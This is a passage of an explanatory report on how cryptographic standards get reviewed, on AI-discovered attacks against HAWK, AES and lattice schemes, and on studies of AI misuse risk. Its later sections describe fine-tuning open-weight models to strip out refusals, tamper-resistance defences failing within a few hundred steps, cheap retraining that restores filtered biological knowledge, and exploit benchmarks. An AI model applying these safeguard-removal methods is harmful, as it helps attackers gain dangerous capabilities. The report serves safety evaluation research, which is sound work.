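For the stronger entries, reviewers measured how close an attack could come to breaking the full cipher. These ciphers repeat the same scrambling operation several times, and each repetition is called a round. If the best attack works on seven rounds and the cipher has ten, the other three are its security margin. Biham calculated each finalist's speed at the smallest number of rounds he considered acceptable, which was 8 of 10 for Rijndael and 17 of 32 for Serpent, its closest rival. NIST described Rijndael's margin as adequate and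 Serpent's as high, but chose Rijndael. Its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance.

Bernstein doubts that the AES finalists received enough scrutiny. NIST allowed nine months for final comments and announced the winner five months later. A group of European experts warned at the time that the effort spent on all five finalists was very limited compared with the 17 person-years that IBM put into DES.

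The public review of AES also missed a serious problem. Common AES programs look up values in tables, and the time a lookup takes can depend on the secret key, so an attacker can work out the key by measuring the timing. Rijndael's designers and NIST had both stated that the cipher was not vulnerable to such attacks. More rounds would not have helped, because the leak comes from the program and not from the mathematics that the contest was set up to test.

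The mathematics of AES has resisted attack well. The best published attack on full AES-128, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key. This is technically a break, but cryptographers still consider the cipher secure because even a search four times faster could not be finished in the lifetime of the universe.

### When reviewers were ignored or too late

NIST did not hold a contest for every standard. In 2006 it approved four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need for making keys, and one of them, Dual EC DRBG, came from the NSA. The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number r that changes at every step. The program multiplies Q by r to produce its output and P by r to produce its next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can multiply the output by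 d:

d × (r × Q) = r × (d × Q) = r × P

The result gives the next secret, which determines all later output. The method drops 16 bits of each output value, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. The published standard did not explain how the NSA had chosen P and Q.

Cryptographers pointed out in 2006 that the output was not properly random. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that the two points could hide a back door of this kind. NIST left the method in place, and RSA Security, a large supplier of encryption software, kept it as the default in one of its products. NIST did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, when newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

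Reviewers had found the flaw in little more than a year, but NIST took another six years to act. Anyone who could substitute their own points could also exploit the back door. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered that intruders had tampered with its firewall software, and researchers found that one of the changes was a new value of Q.

SIKE is a different kind of failure, because reviewers took more than a decade to find the flaw. It was a candidate in NIST's contest for post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. It was based on a scheme published in 2011, and its supporters advertised it as having survived "a decade unscathed". Google and Cloudflare tested it on real web traffic. In July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study. A few weeks later two Belgian researchers published an attack, based on a theorem from 1997, that recovered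 keys within about an hour. A second team found a similar attack independently. An improved version broke the largest parameters, designed to require 2²⁵⁶ operations, in 11 seconds.

The Google and Cloudflare trial had combined SIKE with an established method, which still protected the trial's traffic. Users of MD5, a function for making digital fingerprints of files, fared worse. Its designer published it in 1992, other cryptographers soon expressed doubts, and researchers publicly broke it in 2004. In 2012 researchers discovered that spying software called Flame had been exploiting MD5 since at least 2010, using a variant of the attack that no academic had published. Bernstein points out that a cipher the public has not yet broken may never have been secure, since a large intelligence agency can find the flaw first and keep it secret.

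### What surviving review is worth

Bernstein also tried to put a number on the remaining risk. Let p(M) be the share of published designs that someone publicly breaks within M months, and p(∞) the share that someone will break eventually. A design that has survived for 36 months then turns out to be breakable with probability:

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

In his invented example, 100 of 1,000 designs are broken in the first three years and another 10 over the next twelve. The chance that a design that survives the first three years is bad is then at least 0.01 / 0.9, or slightly more than 1%. That would already be high for something that protects the world's communications.

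*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) tracks the 69 designs that entered NIST's post-quantum contest in 2017. Cryptanalysts broke 20 of them during the first round, which lasted just over a year. The paper counts a design as broken if an attack on its smallest proposed version is known to be easier than searching for an AES-128 key, and as unbroken if the evidence is unclear. The table shows the paper's summary of the results as of late 2023.

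| Group of designs | Share known to be broken by late 2023 |
|---|---|
| All 69 entries | 48% |
| Those still unbroken at the end of round one | 25% |
| Those that NIST selected for round two | 36% |

A design that survived a year of public attack therefore still had a one-in-four chance of failing within the next five years. The designs NIST selected failed at a higher rate than the survivors as a whole. NIST may have favoured efficient designs that were also riskier, or cryptanalysts may have found more flaws in its selections because they concentrated on them. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

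Bernstein's figures overstate the danger to users in one respect, because the study covers the designs as first submitted, in their smallest versions, and some teams later repaired theirs or recommended larger ones. The figures may also understate the danger, since they leave out unpublished attacks. Bernstein has entered several of these contests and is a long-standing critic of NIST, but his definition of a break is strict enough for others to check his count.

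A shortage of reviewers explains part of the failure rate. Few people can do this work, and a contest gives them dozens of new designs to examine at once. AI has begun to ease the shortage.

### HAWK, July 2026

In 2022 NIST began a second contest, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. One entry, HAWK, offered short signatures and fast signing. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged readers of NIST's public forum to look for attacks on all the candidates. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the candidates that advanced, but NIST asked for more work on the relatively new mathematical problem behind HAWK.

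That problem concerns lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the shape of the grid, and the secret key is a set of short steps that generate it. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had described a possible attack in which someone who found an unexpected symmetry of the grid could search a grid with about half as many dimensions. They did not know of a usable symmetry and concluded that HAWK was unaffected. Ludo Pulles is one of HAWK's designers, so the team had published the first half of the attack on its own scheme.

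The first claimed break of HAWK was wrong. On 25 June 2026, four researchers argued that the computation needed to break HAWK grows so slowly with key size that larger keys would not make it secure. Their argument depended on four assumptions they had not tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) described using models from OpenAI and Anthropic to program the attack in about two days, with a few hundred prompts. One step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. The second test was too small to prove much by itself. Stronger evidence was that a quantity that governs the odds of success rose from about 242 to about 87,000 when the size doubled, while the claimed result required slow growth. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, later wrote on the forum that colleagues working with AI had shown the assumption to be invalid.

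A real attack followed on 28 July, when Straznickas and Weis presented the missing symmetry in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Anthropic had found the symmetry with its Claude Mythos Preview model. The attacker first uses the public key to compute a smaller grid that contains the symmetry as one of its shortest vectors, then searches for those vectors, and finally uses the right one to build a key that signs as well as the original. The search is the hardest step, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

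| Version | Dimensions to search: designers' estimate | Dimensions to search: new attack | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 211 | 129 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The work needed to attack HAWK-512 fell by a factor of about four trillion, to 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations. That is still far beyond any computer, but nobody on the forum needed to argue about whether this was a failure, because NIST requires breaking a post-quantum scheme to take at least as much work as searching for an AES-128 key, which it puts at about 2¹⁴³ operations.

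Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The supervisor was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one discarded the crucial idea as unworkable before another developed it.

Outsiders could check the result quickly because Anthropic published a program that attacks HAWK-256. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, and the program then signs a message with the recovered key and tests the signature with NIST's reference software. Readers can see whether that test succeeds without trusting Anthropic or following the proof. According to the security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer on the forum reported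 having confirmed the result within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the first post. They explained that larger parameters would restore its security but make it uncompetitive.

The designers had more than 17 hours to check the attack, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June and agreed with them on when to publish. Coordinated disclosure went smoothly in part because no one was using HAWK, so there was nothing to patch.

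Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical route. The researcher disclosed it in the same discussion, having written it up eleven days before Anthropic's post. This supports the expectation, drawn earlier from Rescorla's model of flaw-finding, that AI makes separate people more likely to find weaknesses in the same target. A laboratory that keeps such an attack secret therefore cannot assume that no one else has it.

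### The slower check of the AES result

Anthropic announced a second attack on the same day, against AES-128 cut down from ten rounds to seven. It improves on an older method in which the attacker builds a huge table of partial results, works through part of the cipher from the other end, and looks for a match. One stage required trying 256 possible values before each search of the table. The model devised a new way to label the entries, which it named the Möbius Bridge. The label is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker can skip the guess. Computing the labels takes extra time, but after further improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on how speed is measured.

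Full AES is not in danger. Even the seven-round attack requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, more than all the world's computers could produce.

For the same reason, nobody can test the attack by running it. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic's programs carry out a complete attack only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, the programs measure individual pieces of the attack, and Anthropic calculates the total from those measurements. The model produced the central idea in about three days and a refined attack within a week. Two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

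Anthropic reports much more confidence in a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, than in the HAWK result. The difference comes more from the kind of evidence available than from the difficulty of the mathematics. The LEA attack runs on a desktop computer in under an hour, so anyone can pick a random key and see whether the program finds it.

False alarms add to reviewers' workload. In early August 2026 a researcher published what he said was a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. Saarinen had an AI system examine the argument, and two of the supporting steps looked wrong. Three other cryptographers then proved that the algorithm does not solve the problem. Contributors to the HAWK discussion proposed that anyone announcing an AI-found attack should supply either a proof that a computer can check or a working attack on a reduced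 version. Saarinen expects conferences to start requiring computer-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution.

He also compared American companies' control over closed models to the US government's efforts in the 1990s to restrict the spread of cryptography, and called for powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography. His own work supports this request to some extent, since he corrected a mistaken attack with AI help, although he used closed models.

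### The lattice results of November 2026

The next discovery concerned cryptography already in use. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards faster. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all use ML-KEM (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Anthropic produced papers about such lattices with unreleased Claude models, and on 16 November it privately sent drafts to several cryptographers and the US government.

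The main paper contains a quantum algorithm that exploits the extra structure. If n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. For very large n, this is far fewer steps than the exponential number cryptographers had expected, but for small n it can be far more. In an invented example, the older attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 16 × (log₂ n)².

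| n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³¹³⁶ |

With these made-up figures, the new attack takes less computation than the old one only when n is somewhere above 4,096. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which increases the computation the new attack needs.

Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and an independent panel of 21 cryptographers released its assessment the same day. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Other papers in the release strengthened the case for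 using lattices without the extra structure, though these are slower.

Computers had checked the proofs. A proof written in a language such as Lean goes through a small, carefully built program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. This check establishes whether a theorem follows from its definitions, so it spares reviewers a month of doubt like the one over the AES result. Someone still has to work out what the theorem means for a phone that uses ML-KEM, which involves deciding whether the definitions match the deployed system, counting the operations at its actual size, and judging how far other people could improve the attack. Ryan expected that work to take weeks or months.

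Opinions already differed on whether the method could become a practical threat. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had tested it and concluded that it could not. The review group thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon and left open whether they would endanger real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, since quantum computers could break the older systems far more easily, and choosing the highest security level each application can support. It also suggested combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, the precaution that had protected users in the SIKE trial.

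The two weeks of private review gave the group time to prepare this advice, but also let rumours spread. *Nature* speculated about a cryptographic breakthrough on 26 November, and *The Guardian* reported two days later that AI laboratories might be holding back important findings. Some people claimed online that someone had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would undermine RSA, one of the most widely used forms of encryption. Then Steve Weis, a co-author of the HAWK attack who works at Anthropic, drew attention to the review group's new website. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported on 29 November that the site listed distinguished cryptographers and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Weis added that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant his post as a hint, but speculation continued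 until the papers appeared.

In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) finds it ironic that people took the creation of a body meant to give calm advice as evidence of catastrophe. She defends the delay and blames commentators for not waiting. Publishing on 16 November would have prevented the rumours about what Anthropic had found, but readers would have had to interpret a new attack on the encryption in their browsers without an independent estimate of the resources it required. That estimate seems worth a few days of false alarm. A delay could be harder to justify for an attack that worked, because a leak during the private period would give criminals a usable method while most defenders remained uninformed.

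Like the 1981 scheme, this was a voluntary review before publication, with government participation. But Anthropic had also sent the drafts to independent cryptographers, who could evaluate the claims in public, and it published within two weeks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI laboratories to also report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. An unsuccessful attack by a powerful model is evidence that a cipher is strong, but outsiders currently learn of it only if the laboratory chooses to tell them.

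## Experiments on safeguards and misuse after release

Failed attacks can provide evidence about the safety of an AI model, just as they can about the security of a cipher. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's staff trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them and measured how dangerous they became. Other researchers have retrained models to see which safeguards survive, and one group tested whether AI helped 153 novices work in a real laboratory.

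### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues pointed out that refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can fine-tune the model before using it. The team therefore fine-tuned a model themselves. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

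The researchers first used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. They rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and refusals fell almost to zero while the model's general abilities stayed intact. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the team used o3 as a reference point. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate the marginal risk. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss compared in biology.

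| Test | What the model has to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory procedure | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
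| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an unpublished procedure went wrong | Lower | Clearly higher |

Testing only the released version of a model can mislead, as the free-response test shows. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than the estimate for human experts. The fine-tuned model remained well below experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built extra training material for that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

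The cybersecurity training had little effect. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. On harder challenges held out for testing, the improvement was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, which require a longer chain of steps, every model failed completely without hints. The fine-tuned model misjudged time limits and abandoned promising approaches, and more hacking practice did not correct these general weaknesses.

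Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. An internal safety group reviewed these test results and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add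 slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

Some of the study's shortcomings exaggerate the risk. The team did not fine-tune the three rival open-weight models, so their scores understate what an attacker could already get from them. Other shortcomings hide risk: the training sets were small, the supporting software was simple, and nobody tried to restore the biological material that OpenAI had left out of the original training data. The weights of gpt-oss stay the same, but fine-tuning methods and the tools people attach to models keep improving, so the worst case may become more severe than it was in August 2025.

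As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. They also read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering.

### Safeguards that resist retraining

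Because fine-tuning removes ordinary refusals so easily, researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make them harder to remove. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack works less well. Another scrambles the internal calculations that harmful requests set off.

Developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps. How long a defence lasts depends heavily on the attacker's settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the choice of examples, and a defence that holds against one combination can fail against another.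 Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Studies of tampering have used different attacks, models and scores, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of Meta's Llama 3 with published defences. They attacked each model in nine ways and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. A grader then gave the model's answers to harmful requests a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

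They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this rule, they could have counted attacks that left a model agreeing to everything but too incompetent to be useful. In one case, an unrestricted attack cut the general knowledge score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%.

No model withstood every attack, and the most damaging attack on each produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.88. The CRL defence reduced that only to 0.87. The TAR defence reduced it by 0.12, but the defended model scored 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Fine-tuning on harmless material also raised the harmfulness scores.

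Larger size did not protect models either. Most of the models tested had eight billion weights or fewer, but in a smaller trial the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

Some defences did help against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its examples harmful, then tuned a defence called Booster to resist it. This lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every version they had tuned this way still scored at least 0.82. Booster might therefore be useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service and can screen its customers' data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train for more steps and use a larger share of harmful examples.

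TamperBench provides part of a verification standard. It sets the attacks, the effort and the scoring, but not the score at which a safeguard has failed. It also measures whether a model answers harmful requests more directly than whether the answers would work.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological material and roughly halving several biology datasets, but this had little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology data. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as expected from its general ability.

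O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more aggressively. They worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.
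2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts and by AI, judged whether each remaining document was really about the dangerous subject or was ordinary biology.

The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. For the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word search had caught.

To measure the effect of filtering, the team used questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original test, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the four answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models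 did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing material back into the models, using the 24,453 scientific documents on which they had based the word list. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those later safeguards but did not restore the dangerous knowledge to the filtered models.

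The computation needed to overcome this resistance is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor, or roughly $50 at current rental prices. Their figure assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues thought that data might be the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000. Nobody has yet measured how much good data an attacker would need.

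An attacker may also give the model the missing facts instead of retraining it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A safeguard called circuit breaking, added after pretraining, made the models much worse at using the summaries. However, every safeguard the team tried, including circuit breaking, failed when they combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

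How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper to give a model could also read it themselves. A novice may still benefit from a model that can explain the paper or combine several. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody had directly tested whether the same is true of large models. If it is, filtering would keep some of its value even when the model has a search engine.

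Filtering also appears to work better against some dangers than others. It removed specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but other teams had less success using it against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency like toxicity from many sources because it does not depend on precise facts.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen data filtering by also interrupting pretraining at intervals to push the model away from predicting the unwanted text correctly. They used medical papers as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. In a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's performance. If the cost of the $50 attack on the "Deep Ignorance" models also rose 20-fold, it would reach $1,000.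 That might discourage a casual user but not the well-funded attacker whom OpenAI imagined.

### Biological models trained without viruses

Some AI models work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting units that researchers have hidden. It can then estimate how a mutation would change what a protein does, which helps in designing vaccines but could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and several have left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

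To test that precaution, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They scored how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Filtering had a greater effect on viral protein scores in larger models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. The score for other proteins rose by about 0.23 either way.

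The drop in performance varied widely between viruses. Most of the average drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models had handled best. For the family that includes influenza, the unfiltered model had less ability to lose, and the filtered model predicted mutations almost as well.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. Average performance on viral proteins recovered in models of every size, while performance on other proteins fell slightly. The largest model cost the most to restore, between $47 and $79 in computing. Much larger models might cost considerably more, but most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, which lowers the cost of this attack.

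Fine-tuning may not be the only way to recover an excluded ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers trained it without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The researchers checked the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, and also examined its internal calculations for information about mutations and disease severity. Someone with the weights can extract such information even if the model's ordinary output does not reveal it.

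Maiwald and colleagues did find some support for controlling data. Models trained without data on one family of viruses usually learned little about it from the others. Keeping newly collected sequences out of public databases might therefore limit what future models can do, though it would also hinder researchers who need those sequences. The team published its methods and results but withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code.

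### Novices in a real laboratory

All of these experiments test models on a computer, but a model that scores well on questions about laboratory work may not help a beginner who has to keep cells alive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

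The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. They then had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals and an inventory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

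The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The middle three represent the core of reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

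With so few successes, this result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI preventing three-quarters of the successes or more than doubling them. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so they recruited too few people to detect a difference at the much lower rates they observed. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three.

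The AI group did better on most other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. A combined analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

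The chat records show that participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. This may be part of why AI did not help more, since beginners would have had trouble noticing such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone else do it. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

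Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the result has become less informative since the trial. For most of the trial, participants had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3; GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks. Newer models make fewer of the errors in DNA sequences that held participants back, and people have had more practice at using AI. The trial may now be more relevant to open-weight models than to closed ones. Open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, so models about as capable as those in the trial have probably been available to download since the middle of 2026, and their users can remove the refusals.

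### From experiments to real attackers

Each of these studies assumes a particular kind of attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. In these terms, Wallace and colleagues tested an AI expert with a large budget, while Hong and colleagues tested beginners who had an excellent laboratory but only eight weeks. Neither study covers a small group with one trained biologist and two years to work.

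Retraining experiments can show whether a safeguard survives a specified attack, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. A randomised trial can show whether a model helps people like the participants under the trial's conditions.

Neither design can measure how often real attackers succeed. In a hypothetical example, a model makes each attempt at a serious attack 1.4 times as likely to work. If there are ten attempts a year, and each would have a 1% chance of success without the model, the model raises the expected number of successes from one every ten years to about one every seven. With 1,000 such attempts a year, the expected number rises from ten a year to 14. The experiments can help estimate the multiplier, but not the number of attempts or their chance of success without the model.

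The model might also change the number of attempts. In the laboratory trial, more people in the AI group started the tasks, so someone planning an attack might be less inclined to give up at the beginning. However, the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police, and a real attacker could fail at any of these.

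## Government and laboratory tests of released models

A computer can check whether an attack works, so testing a model's hacking ability doesn't require volunteers or a laboratory. Between June and October 2026, government institutes and companies published such tests of four Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The tests measure what a model can do by itself, so they do not show how much it would help a human attacker.

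Most test results came out after the weights were available to download. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within NIST, released its assessment a month later. For Kimi K3, however, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

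### Tasks, simulated networks and benchmarks

A narrow task tests a single skill, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI has 96 of these tasks. The easiest are suited to a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

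A model can do well on narrow tasks and still struggle on a range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest narrow tasks in AISI's tests, Digital Today reported. It took under eleven minutes to finish one that might take an expert 12 hours. But it completed the range The Last Ones in only two of ten attempts, and no model completed a second range that imitates an industrial control system. On a range, one failed step can end the attack. AISI cannot always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

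The ranges are also easier to attack than many real networks. They have no defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers made sure that a route to the target exists.

Two public benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, appear in many of the published comparisons. In CyberGym, the model receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it, usually by crashing the program. ExploitBench starts further along. Its designers, at Carnegie Mellon University, chose 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, then builds the most powerful attack it can. A grading program runs the attack and checks for 16 possible results, which fall into four broad stages:

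1. The attack reaches the faulty code and crashes the program.
2. It reads or changes memory that should be out of reach.
3. It controls which instruction the program runs next.
4. It runs code of the attacker's choosing, which security specialists call arbitrary code execution.

The score is the percentage of these results that the model achieves across all 41 flaws.

### Why the two benchmarks diverge

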